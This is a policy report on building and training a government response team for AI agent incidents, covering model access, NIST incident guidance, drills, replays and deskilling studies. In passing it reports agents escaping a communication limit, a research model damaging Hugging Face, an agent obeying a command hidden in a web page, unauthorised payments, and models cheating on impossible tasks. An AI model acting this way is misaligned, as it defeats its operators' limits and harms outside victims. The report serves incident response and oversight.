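| By early September | AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release |
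| 1 September | Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved partners, without giving it to AISI |
| 22 September | Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
| Late September | Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until US authorities had tested them |
| 12 October | Britain's AI minister announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models |

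AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had not given its Mythos 5.1 model to any organisation outside the United States, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Anthropic had never before left AISI out of its pre-release testing.

The evidence for a wider ban is less direct. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that Politico attributed the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, and that a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that the US government wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. A senior official described this as the policy for every new frontier model, which is hard to reconcile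 with AISI's early access to Astra. British ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access beyond Mythos 5.1.

The announcement of 12 October reversed the American policy, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. In The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, the minister, Kanishka Narayan, named only one of the models AISI was testing, Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The September request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so the announcement doesn't show which of those companies' new models AISI had. Asked whether the access would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

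About six weeks separated the launch of Mythos 5.1 from the announcement. An experienced tester's general skills probably wouldn't fade much in that time, but knowledge of particular models could have gone out of date quickly, because Anthropic and OpenAI launched four models in the first three weeks. De Zoete's defence was that AISI still tested "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps". This is a reasonable answer if the aim is to tell ministers roughly how capable AI has become. It is less reassuring for incident response, where investigators may have to understand how a particular model tends to behave and the shorthand its agents use with each other.

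AISI can test a publicly released model like any customer, but only with the developer's safeguards switched on. This access wouldn't have covered Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic never put on general sale, or the unreleased research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. Testers can also use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. AISI found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had cyber skills similar to those of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. A team with only open-weight models could therefore practise its methods, but on systems about half a year behind those most likely to cause the next incident.

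### CAISSI's smaller budget and missing director

CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November. If each specialist cost $250,000 a year with overheads, the whole budget would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. In a single case, the Hugging Face investigators used free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000, or 4% of CAISSI's annual budget.

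The centre belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. It tests frontier models and their safeguards, and helps write voluntary standards. In May 2026 NIST held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants from government, industry, universities and civil society. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST now plans to revise its main guide to incident response and start a community whose members exchange lessons. The revised guide may have one part on cyber incidents involving AI and another on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. The community could also hold tabletop exercises, in which people talk through an imaginary emergency. Staff can interrupt all of this work, and it teaches them whom to call in a crisis, but it gives them little practice at reading agent records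 or establishing a cause.

CAISI has had trouble keeping staff and leaders. A new director arrived in April 2026 and the administration fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has also been acting director since then. ABC News reports other departures but doesn't give a number. In August, members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular AI systems. By then, OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

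Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the White House had recently asked CAISSI's officials to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that political staff could alter or suppress the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre influence and money. The White House didn't answer specific questions about CAISSI. Its statement described the president's new Super Intelligence Force, a report on AI risks that he has commissioned from his science advisers, and his intention to keep the United States in the lead.

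Staff may have kept testing models after the halt in publication and sent the results to other officials. But outside researchers can't find mistakes in reports they never see. EIS officers have to defend their conclusions before a scientific audience so that others can find their mistakes. CAISI has continued to publish guidance, including its most detailed work on agent incidents.

In autumn 2026, AISI had money and staff, but Washington could restrict its access to the models. CAISI was in the same country as the models' developers, and its government wanted American testing to come first, but CAISI had few resources and no permanent head.

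### What the October guidance asks of developers

On 16 October 2026 NIST published ten voluntary practices for responding to AI incidents with CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency. The practices drew partly on CAISI's experience of testing frontier models, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. They are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. AISI and CAISI also evaluate such models, so parts of the advice suit them too.

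*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) defines a control incident as an event in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the explicit or implicit limits their operator has set. Those limits may define the agents' task or keep humans in charge. An incident counts whether it occurs in development, testing or use, and whether or not it affects an outsider. A near miss is an event that carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming a control incident but didn't become one.

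The agencies define "uninstructed" narrowly. If a criminal hides a command in a web page and an agent obeys it, they treat the agent as instructed, even though its operator never wanted the action. The Hugging Face attack would therefore count as a control incident, but an intrusion in which hackers direct an agent would not, however autonomously the agent worked. The agencies also distinguish control incidents, where the AI system is the source, from ordinary cyber incidents, where the system or its information is the target. One event can be both. A control incident can also happen without any hacking, as when an agent makes payments that nobody authorised.

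The word "significant" leaves room for disagreement. OpenAI's alert of 27 June, for example, concerned agents exchanging messages. Under these definitions, somebody could call the exchange a control incident, because the agents had escaped a limit on communication, or a near miss, because they had so far done little with it. Somebody else could dismiss it as ordinary behaviour in a hacking test. The agencies ask each organisation to set its own criteria and a severity score for such events, and list severity scores among the subjects that need more work. Until a common scale exists, companies may rate similar events differently, and a government team couldn't sort the reports as the NTSB sorts accidents into four classes.

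On personnel, the agencies ask organisations to:

- run drills and simulations that cover detection, response, recovery and reporting;
- open channels through which outsiders can report incidents;
- work with independent auditors and evaluators;
- start or resume a training run, test or deployment only when senior leaders accept the risk.

Unlike the rules for American mine rescuers, the advice on drills doesn't specify how many hours to train or how often. It also sets no standard of performance. An AI developer could follow the October advice by holding one tabletop exercise a year. The evidence on skill fade suggests this would be too little for any task that staff must perform quickly and accurately.

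Several of the other practices address problems that hampered investigators in the summer. The agencies ask organisations to preserve the model's weights (the numbers set during training) and enough records to reconstruct what each agent did, according to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. They also ask that people verify the key facts and that a model from a different family cross-check them. The outside investigators at OpenAI had relied on the company's own model. After an incident, the agencies want staff to replay the agent's recorded actions to see whether the strengthened controls would have caught it. Replaying an old case could also serve as a drill, though the agencies don't present it as one.

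The Hugging Face investigators found that preserving a model doesn't give outsiders the right to run it. A government team would need an agreement or a legal power to run the model, and voluntary practices provide neither.

### What the reports would give a government team

Organisations must still meet any legal duty to report cyber incidents to CISA. After that, the agencies ask them to voluntarily send CAISSI and the NSA details of control incidents and near misses, focusing on what the agent did without permission and why. A separate Senate bill would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

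The reports could become numerous. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by an executive of the security company Mitiga, counts about 30 accounts of unauthorised actions disclosed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta between July and October 2026. His own tally of laboratory reports and documented cases exceeds 80. These figures work out to between seven and twenty a month, excluding near misses. He has a commercial interest in the problem looking large, but even his lower figure would give a small team a steady supply of reports to study.

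Reading company reports would do more to keep a team up to date than to keep its skills from fading, because the company's staff have already chosen the evidence and settled on an explanation by the time a report arrives.

The Mitiga executive mainly complains that the guidance neglects victims. About half of the incidents he counts reached an outside party, and none of those organisations was training or testing an agent at the time. The agencies do ask developers to notify the parties affected and to share timelines and transcripts with their responders. But advice written for developers gives little help to a victim who discovers an intrusion before the developer does, and who may not know that an agent was responsible. Hugging Face's records were essential to explaining the July attack, so a response team would need to hear from victims too.

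### Proposals for investigating incidents

AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre are working out how Britain's existing bodies should handle AI agent incidents, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The government warned that such an incident could spread faster and wider than those it is set up to handle, and that responding would require "new expertise and capabilities". It is also examining how to identify and report near misses, possibly through the law that its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would create. Ministers have promised to work out the details with Parliament, technical experts and the operators concerned, so the staff, powers and ordinary duties of any response team are still undecided.

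American policy has so far leaned towards adding AI to existing response teams. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) quotes the administration's AI Action Plan, which calls for AI incident response to become part of existing doctrine and good practice in the public and private sectors. One advantage is that cyber responders already practise on real intrusions. But a control incident can happen without any hacking, and a cyber team that sees one control incident a year may not know how the model normally behaves.

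Some members of Congress want a dedicated investigator. A bipartisan bill reported in mid-November would create a cyber and AI review board (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, has introduced the Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act. ExecutiveGov describes a five-member independent board without regulatory powers, which is close to the NTSB's design. The board could subpoena evidence and would have to publish its findings and recommendations.

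Markey's board would also have work between incidents. The bill directs it to examine near misses, weaknesses that recur across sectors, and failures of oversight or response. Organisations and individuals could report near misses voluntarily and anonymously. Anonymity should encourage people to admit embarrassing mistakes, but it could prevent investigators from asking follow-up questions about what the agent did. The board could protect people's identities and still get those answers if its staff spoke to each person before removing the name from the report.

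The bill's main limit is that it covers only cyber incidents, in federal civilian systems and elsewhere, especially in critical infrastructure. The Hugging Face attack might qualify, but an agent that made unauthorised payments without breaking into anything might not. A board with part-time members that investigated only major incidents would also repeat the weaknesses of the Cyber Safety Review Board. Markey's board would be more useful than its predecessor, and harder to stop, if it had permanent investigators and regularly examined near misses.

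### The case for surge staff

The Institute for Law and AI, a research organisation, has argued for relying on surge staff, citing cost and the fact that much of the expertise is outside government.

The saving could be large. The hypothetical team of twelve uses 624 person-weeks a year and faces two six-week emergencies. A permanent core of four, joined by six outsiders for each emergency, would use 280. Keeping a pool of twelve outsiders, so that six could usually come, and paying each for two weeks of practice a year would raise the total to 304. If outsiders charged the same rates as permanent staff, this would cost a little under half as much as the permanent team. Outsiders would probably charge more, because AI companies compete for the same people, but the employer could pay them more and still save money.

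Expertise is also a strong argument for surge staff. The people who investigated the Hugging Face attack came from METR and Redwood Research and work with frontier models every day. A government employee who spent a quiet year waiting for an incident would know less about current models than they did. Surge staff wouldn't depend on AISI's access to new models, since some of them would use those models in their ordinary jobs.

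But the same case shows why outside experts need a practised permanent team to join. The investigators could conclude little from their first visit because records were missing. Such a team could have asked for the full message board on the first day, arranged the computing and checked the sample of transcripts before the specialists arrived. It could also have kept the lessons for the next case, whereas outside experts take much of what they learn back to their own employers.

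Outsiders may also be unavailable when an emergency comes, as most of UK-PHRST's reservists were during the pandemic. An incident involving several AI companies would create the same problem, because each company would want to keep its best people. Those who could come might have to judge their employer or a competitor. Some would need a security clearance before they could see the evidence, and waits for clearance have already delayed CISA's recruits. The core team therefore has to recruit, vet and train its surge staff during quiet periods.

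A fellowship could supply part of the core staff. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, an American organisation that places specialists in government jobs, has endorsed an AI Rapid Response Fellowship. Fellows would bring recent knowledge of AI models, as EIS officers bring new methods to the CDC, but would take it with them when their terms ended. The EIS survives this turnover because its supervisors stay. CAISI has an acting director and has recently lost staff, so it would have fewer experienced people to teach new fellows how to run an investigation.

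## A steady workload for an AI response team

The five established teams fill their quiet periods in different ways, and an AI response team could borrow something from each.

| Team | Call rate | Main work in quiet periods | Required practice | Length of service | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB aviation staff | About ten new domestic accidents each a year | Small accidents, laboratory work | No known minimum, but the law guarantees a supply of cases | Often a whole career | Cases pile up when staff are short; little practice in leading |
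| EIS officers | About one Epi-Aid and a few other investigations each a year | Surveillance and analysis for a host | Nine activities, one of them a field investigation | Two years | Half leave every July, so everything depends on supervisors |
| UK-PHRST | 26 outbreak responses in five years | Research and training abroad | Security courses and a simulated deployment | Depends on funding, at one point about eight months at a time | Too few people; little sign that anyone used the research |
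| US coal mine rescue teams | Often none for years | Ordinary mining, drills, contests | 96 hours and two contests a year | No fixed term | Drills cover only hazards that somebody thought of |
| CISA responders | 30,000 incidents sorted in 2025; full investigations unknown | Threat hunts, red team exercises, advisories | No known minimum | No fixed term, but nearly a third of CISA's staff left by mid-2025 | Preventive work stops first when money runs out |

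An AI response team would do well to investigate small incidents with the methods it uses for large ones, as the NTSB does, because agent incidents now happen often enough to supply the cases. The NTSB's duty to take every case would be a poor fit, since it helped produce a backlog of 442 old investigations. The team could also routinely measure how many incidents go unreported, as the EIS does, which it needs to know because it will depend on voluntary reports from developers.

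UK-PHRST's best idea is to write a study plan and get it approved before an outbreak. The AI equivalent is an experiment that investigators can run on a model within days of an incident, because the developer has already agreed to give access and somebody has already paid for the computing. An AI team could also set a minimum amount of practice and a maximum gap between sessions, as the mine rescue rules do. It could run exercises like those of CISA's red teams, in which somebody knows the right answer, so investigators can find out what they missed.

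The miners' ordinary job is the hardest feature to copy because government responders don't work inside AI companies and AI models change much faster than mines do.

### How quickly knowledge of a model goes out of date

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests of AI models into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 held the top score for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Between then and June 2026 the lead changed hands 17 times, and the median time at the top was about seven weeks. The count could change, because Epoch AI adopted a new statistical method for the index on 4 November 2026.

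Leading models are replaced after about seven weeks, faster than skills fade. In Tatel's analysis, people took about 6.5 months to lose half of the accuracy that training had added on physical skills, long enough for about four leading models to come and go. The comparison is loose, because one figure describes people and the other describes products, but it suggests that the team should set its timetable by how quickly models become obsolete.

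For some purposes, seven weeks is too short an interval. The Decoder notes that the jumps between leading models have become smaller, and an investigator who understood the last leading model probably knows a good deal about the next. Skills such as securing evidence hardly depend on the model.

It is too slow in other ways. The index measures what models can do, and how a model tends to behave can change without affecting its score. The research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was for internal use only, so it would not have appeared in any public ranking. A team that looked only at new leaders would study seven or eight models a year and miss most of the ones that could cause an incident.

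### An illustrative year

The plan below is for a team of 24 people who each work 220 days a year, for a total of 5,280 person-days. All its figures are assumptions, and a real team would replace them with numbers from its own records after a year. The last two columns show the same plan if incidents double.

| Work | Assumption | Planned year | Major incidents double | All incidents double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
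| Major incidents | Three, each needing 8 people for 30 days | 720 | 1,440 | 1,440 |
| Routine cases and near misses | 60, each needing 2 people for 10 days | 1,200 | 1,200 | 2,400 |
| New-model checks | 25, each needing 3 people for 5 days | 375 | 375 | 375 |
| Drills | One day a month for everybody | 288 | 288 | 288 |
| Longer studies | Four of 200 days | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| Placements | Three people for a full year | 660 | 660 | 660 |
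| **Total** | | **4,043** | **4,763** | **5,963** |
| **Left over** | | **1,237 (23%)** | **517 (10%)** | **−683 (−13%)** |

Sixty routine cases a year is plausible. Manifold's list of public agent incidents averages about 48 a year, and the lower of the Mitiga executive's two counts works out to about 84. A national team wouldn't handle all of these, but it would also receive near misses that never became public. Three major incidents is a cautious guess, as there had been only one clear example in 2026 by early December.

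The remaining time, about one day a week for each person, has to cover management, recruitment, writing up lessons, training surge staff and cases that take longer than planned. Without it, the plan would fail the first time an investigation overran.

Sixty cases with two people each and 25 checks with three people each make 195 turns at substantial hands-on work a year. Shared among 24 people, that would be about eight turns each, or one every six to seven weeks, which is roughly how long a leading model stays in the lead. The monthly drills fill the gaps between turns.

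But only about three of those eight turns are model checks. On average, each team member would check a new model every 17 weeks, and the lead would change at least twice in that time. The three people who check a model therefore have to teach the others what they found, and the next monthly drill is a convenient time to do it.

### When emergencies overlap

With three people on placement, 21 remain at base. People who work 220 of the year's 260 weekdays are away for about 15% of them, so around 18 would be at work on an ordinary day. Two major incidents at once need 16 people. The team could staff both by suspending the studies, the model checks and most routine cases, which would leave two people to receive new reports and keep the evidence in open cases safe. Three incidents need all 24 members, including those on placement and on leave, so the team would have to bring in surge staff or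 send fewer people to each incident.

How often this would happen depends on how incidents arrive. Suppose three start at random times in a year and each lasts six weeks. The average number open is then 3 × 6 ÷ 52, or 0.35. The chance that none is open is e^−0.35, about 71%, and the chance that exactly one is open is 0.35 × e^−0.35, about 24%. Two or more would be open the remaining 5% of the time, or two and a half weeks a year. A third incident would start while two others were open about once every seven years.

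If the number of major incidents doubled from three to six, two or more would be open at once for about eight weeks a year, and a third would overlap with them nearly every year. Triple emergencies would be more than six times as frequent. The true risk is probably higher, because AI incidents may come in clusters. Many companies may use the same model, and competing developers tend to release similar models at about the same time.

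The team has enough person-days to handle twice as many major incidents, though with only 10% of its time in reserve. It couldn't also handle twice as many routine cases. Capping routine cases would do less harm than cancelling all four studies, which would cover the shortfall but lose the team its best chance of finding a pattern across many incidents. From 120 reports, the team might draw 30 at random, choose another 30 because they look new, and send the other 60 reporters a short reply. The random half lets the team learn what ordinary incidents look like, which it can't learn from hand-picked cases.

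### What a new-model check contains

An AI response team should use AISI's test results instead of repeating the tests. Its own check has a narrower purpose, which is to learn what an investigator would need to know if the model caused an incident next week. Fifteen person-days could divide as follows:

| Step | Person-days | What it keeps current |
|---|---|---|
| Arrange access, and find out which records the developer keeps and for how long | 2 | Knowing what evidence to ask for |
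| Run a fixed set of agent tasks, some of them impossible | 4 | Re-running models and spotting bad habits |
| Read a random sample of the records by hand | 4 | Understanding the agents' shorthand |
| Have the model analyse an old incident whose explanation is known | 3 | Knowing which mistakes it makes as an analyst |
| Write two pages on what has changed since the previous model | 2 | The knowledge of everybody else on the team |

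The set includes impossible tasks, like some of those in OpenAI's July test, to see whether the model looks for ways to cheat. While reading the records, the staff should also compare each agent's chain of thought with its actions. The chain of thought has already become less revealing in one leading model, so investigators need to check how much it reveals in each new one.

Comparing two models takes many more runs than the 59 needed to catch a habit that appears in 5% of one model's runs. Suppose the old model cheats in 5% of runs and the new one in 15%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of runs for each model is roughly

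7.84 × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.85) ÷ 0.10² ≈ 137.

Computers can do this overnight, so staff spend their time mainly on reading the results. Someone should still watch the runs as they happen, and the machines should have no internet access. A response team that caused its own incident, as AISI did in July 2026, would have trouble investigating incidents elsewhere.

The quality of the check depends on the team's access to the model. Without an agreement, the team would have to wait for the public version, perhaps weeks or months after the developer had begun using the model internally.

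### Replaying old incidents on new models

A replay gives a new model the tasks, tools and computer set-up of a past incident to see whether it behaves as the old model did. The new model chooses its own actions, unlike in the replays of recorded actions that NIST, CISA and the NSA recommend, so nobody knows beforehand what it will do.

The records of such a run also make good practice material for investigators:

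1. One member of staff, the case keeper, rebuilds the old set-up without internet access and changes the details that published reports have made famous.
2. The keeper runs the new model many times and selects a few runs, some with misbehaviour and some without.
3. Two colleagues who haven't seen the set-up receive an incomplete set of records. It might contain about 30% of the relevant activity, like OpenAI's second set of transcripts.
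4. They ask for whatever they think is missing and write an explanation.
5. The keeper compares their explanation with what happened, and tells them which gaps they failed to notice.

The plan doesn't need a separate entry for replays, because the keeper can run the model as part of a new-model check and save the investigation for a drill day.

A replay in which the model behaves well is weak evidence that the problem has gone. The model may have been trained on the published reports on the Hugging Face attack, so it might recognise the situation even after the keeper has changed the names. Like mine rescue drills, replays are also limited to preparing people for kinds of incident that have already happened.

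A team would learn little about the newest systems from a replay on an open-weight model. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber capabilities by six to seven months, and at the current pace the lead changes about four times in that period.

### What a drill tests

Part of each monthly drill could be a discussion exercise. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026), a set of slides from the investment organisation In-Q-Tel, describes a 60-minute role-play about a fictional AI failure. In one scenario, a data scientist discovers bias in the tool that analysts are using to judge whether a politically explosive video is fake. An exercise like this tests whether people know who makes decisions and whom to call.

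Brennen also lists nine topics that an organisation's policy on AI incidents should address, and several would make good drill questions. One is the chain of custody, the record of everyone who has handled the evidence. Another is whether to keep watching a misbehaving system or step in. This choice is hard in an agent incident because stopping the agents protects potential victims but may make it impossible to learn what the agents were doing. OpenAI's on-call staff faced a version of it on 27 June.

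Existing plans mostly prepare people for attacks rather than agent incidents. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) recommends discussion exercises and contests between attackers and defenders, and its six sample playbooks all concern attacks by people, such as feeding an AI system false data. Brennen reports that 95% of 169 AI incidents made public between 1988 and 2021 involved no attacker. Those incidents predate today's agents, so the figure isn't a forecast. Still, a team that drilled only from the six playbooks would never rehearse an agent incident.

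In the Coalition for Secure AI's example of how to divide responsibilities, an incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline and an AI engineer does it. Both would normally work for the developer, so a government team can't rehearse this decision alone. Perhaps four of the twelve drills a year should include outsiders. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Washington research institute CNAS, recommends regular exercises that bring together government, companies and non-profits.

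The other eight drills could be timed, practical and individually marked. A responder might have an hour to copy a running message board without altering it, or to trace 20 messages to the agents that wrote them. Another drill might be to find the falsified commands in a transcript. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that skill should be tested without AI help, after a delay, and on tasks that differ from the training. A drill that met all three conditions would be much harder to pass than an end-of-course exercise, and would better predict how someone would perform in an emergency.

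The questions also need to change. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), an interview study of security analysts, one interviewee describes a badge system that generates its own training material, so that "no one can just memorize old questions".

### Placements with AI developers

A year at an AI developer would teach a responder which records the company keeps, who understands them, and how its models behave before release. A responder working alongside OpenAI's researchers in spring 2026 would have had a good chance of hearing about the agents' message board, and would have known whom to ask when the alerts came.

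The same closeness creates a conflict of interest. The responder might later have to investigate friends, or a company she hopes will hire her, since AI developers can pay far more than a government. Even the unpaid outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack worried about how other companies would react to a harsh report. A host could also show visitors only what reflects well on it.

Some rules would reduce the problem. The government should keep paying the salary, the host should have no access to the team's cases, and nobody should investigate a former host for, say, two years after returning. If the team sent one person a year to each of three developers, the last rule would exclude the current visitor and the previous two from any case at a given developer. Two more people would be away at the other developers. That would leave 19 who could take the case, about 16 of them at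 work on an average day, which should be enough.

Rules can do little about a responder who wants a job at the host organization. At least one of the three people could instead go to a company that hosts other people's software, such as Hugging Face, and see agent incidents from a victim's side. This would reduce the conflict of interest but not remove it, since victims also have an interest in how an investigation assigns blame.

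The recall terms also need care, because a host is least likely to release its visitor gladly when the emergency is its own.

### How much routine work to give to AI agents

An AI response team needs AI analysts because a large incident can produce far more records than people have time to read. The interviews in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* show that security analysts already use language models to write reports and search logs. But people who stop doing this work themselves may get worse at it and no longer notice when the AI is wrong.

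The closest evidence is a study of colonoscopies (examinations of the bowel with a camera). In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark suspicious growths on the doctor's screen. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the AI was on. The researchers compared 795 examinations in the three months before the change with 648 done without AI in the three months after it. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

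Before the change, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, when working without AI, they did so in 22.4%, a drop of six percentage points (plausible range 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The study doesn't prove that AI caused the fall, because the researchers compared two periods and couldn't randomly assign doctors to a group without AI. In the commentary *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Zhou (2025) notes that the patients differed between the periods and that the study doesn't report how long doctors spent looking. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the change, so a heavier workload might explain the result. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical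 reasoning, found no other direct evidence that clinicians lose skill in this way.

A later trial in Norway found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. They counted the colonoscopies in which doctors found a growth of at least five millimetres.

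| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse after AI was removed than before it was introduced. Some of the less experienced doctors performed few examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest change. Pedersen and colleagues also point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any loss of skill may therefore disappear once people go back to working without help.

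An AI response team would face the same situation as in the Polish case. Its members would use AI analysts every week, then suddenly have to work without them in an emergency. That could happen if a model's filters blocked it from processing records of a hack, or if the model had taken part in the incident.

### Learning a new subject with AI

The colonoscopy studies concern skills that doctors already had. An AI response team also has to learn about each new model, and a randomised trial suggests that AI help can get in the way of learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how software developers learned an unfamiliar Python library. According to Anthropic's published account, 52 mostly junior engineers took part. Half could use an AI assistant during a 35-minute coding task, and everybody then took a quiz without AI.

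The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the group without it. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. The largest gap in scores was in debugging, or finding what is wrong with a piece of code, which is the skill closest to an investigator's.

How people used the AI seemed to matter. Twelve participants relied on it to write or repair their code, and their average scores on the quiz were below 40%. Another twelve asked it for explanations or tested their own understanding with it, and their groups averaged 65% or more. Participants chose how to use the AI, so the more capable ones may have chosen the better ways. The quiz came minutes after the task, so the trial can't show what anyone remembered a month later. Anthropic sells AI coding tools and had no obvious reason to exaggerate the harm.

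*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) reports another experiment, in which 54 computing students built a small game as a web page. One group used an AI agent that edited the code directly, and the other used a chatbot that gave only short, general examples. The agent group worked faster and more accurately but scored much lower on questions about their own code. When both groups then had to extend their programs without the agent, the agent group did only slightly better, even though they had started from better code.

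Other experiments, however, found learning gains among people who used AI. In *Coach not crutch* (2025), people who had practised writing with AI improved more on a test one day later. In a randomised experiment by Reyes, students who had used AI still showed learning gains after a week, and these gains were larger among those who had asked it to explain ideas than among those who had asked it to write text. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), an overview, reports mixed results. Most of this research covers beginners over hours or days. A registered trial, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, tests junior and expert lawyers twice, three months apart, which is closer to what an employer needs to know.

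### Keeping part of every case unaided

Even managers who understand the risk may let skills decline. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organisation that checks its work with both people and an automated checker. The better the checker, the less the organisation gains from extra human skill, so it pays for less practice. In the paper's example, a more informative checker raises the share of errors caught from 86.8% to 99.3% while it is working. But when it first fails, people alone catch only 21.5%, compared with 75.0% in an organisation that had a weaker checker and kept its staff in practice. These figures depend on chosen inputs, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't measure its size.

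Some regulators prevent this by requiring recent practice. Gan and Gan cite an American rule that airline pilots must have made three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days. Nuclear reactor operators must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter. If an AI response team copied the reactor rule and required 28 days of unaided work a year, its 24 members would spend 672 person-days a year on it, more than half the time planned for routine cases. Managers would be tempted to drop the rule as soon as the team got busy.

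A less time-consuming rule is to do part of every case without AI. Before seeing any AI analysis, each of the two investigators would spend a day reading random extracts from the records and writing down what they think happened. They would then compare their accounts with each other and with the AI's. This takes 120 person-days a year, a tenth of the time for routine cases, and gives each person about five days of unaided work. Hand-reading in the new-model checks adds about four days, and half of the monthly drills add another six, for a total of about 15 days a year, or 7% of each person's working time.

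Comparing findings afterwards matters as much as spending a day working without AI. In the Polish study, doctors still did 47% of their examinations without AI after its introduction, but their detection rate fell anyway. A doctor working alone seldom learns that she missed a growth, whereas two investigators who read the same extracts separately can each see what the other noticed.

The rest of the work could divide like this:

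| Task | Who does it | How the team checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the full set of logs | Agents | People trace a random sample by hand |
| Building a timeline | Agents | People compare it with times they know exactly |
| Filling in forms and report templates | Agents | The lead investigator reads the result |
| Deciding what to preserve and what else to ask for | People | A colleague reviews the decision after the case |
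| Interviewing staff and victims | People | A second interviewer keeps notes |
| Explaining why the agent acted | People first, then agents | The team discusses every disagreement |

This division is a starting point, and the team would need to check whether it works. Twice a year, each person could take an unaided test on an incident they hadn't seen. The team could use the scores to spot declining skills before an emergency.

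The team should start retraining before anybody falls below the standard, because training takes time to work. Gan and Gan give an example in which people lose 10% of their ability each period and new training takes four periods to have an effect. To stay at or above the minimum through the three losses before then, people must start retraining while their ability is at least 1 ÷ 0.9³, or about 1.37, times the minimum. At those rates, a team that needed its members to find half of the planted errors in a test should start retraining when the average fell to about 69%.
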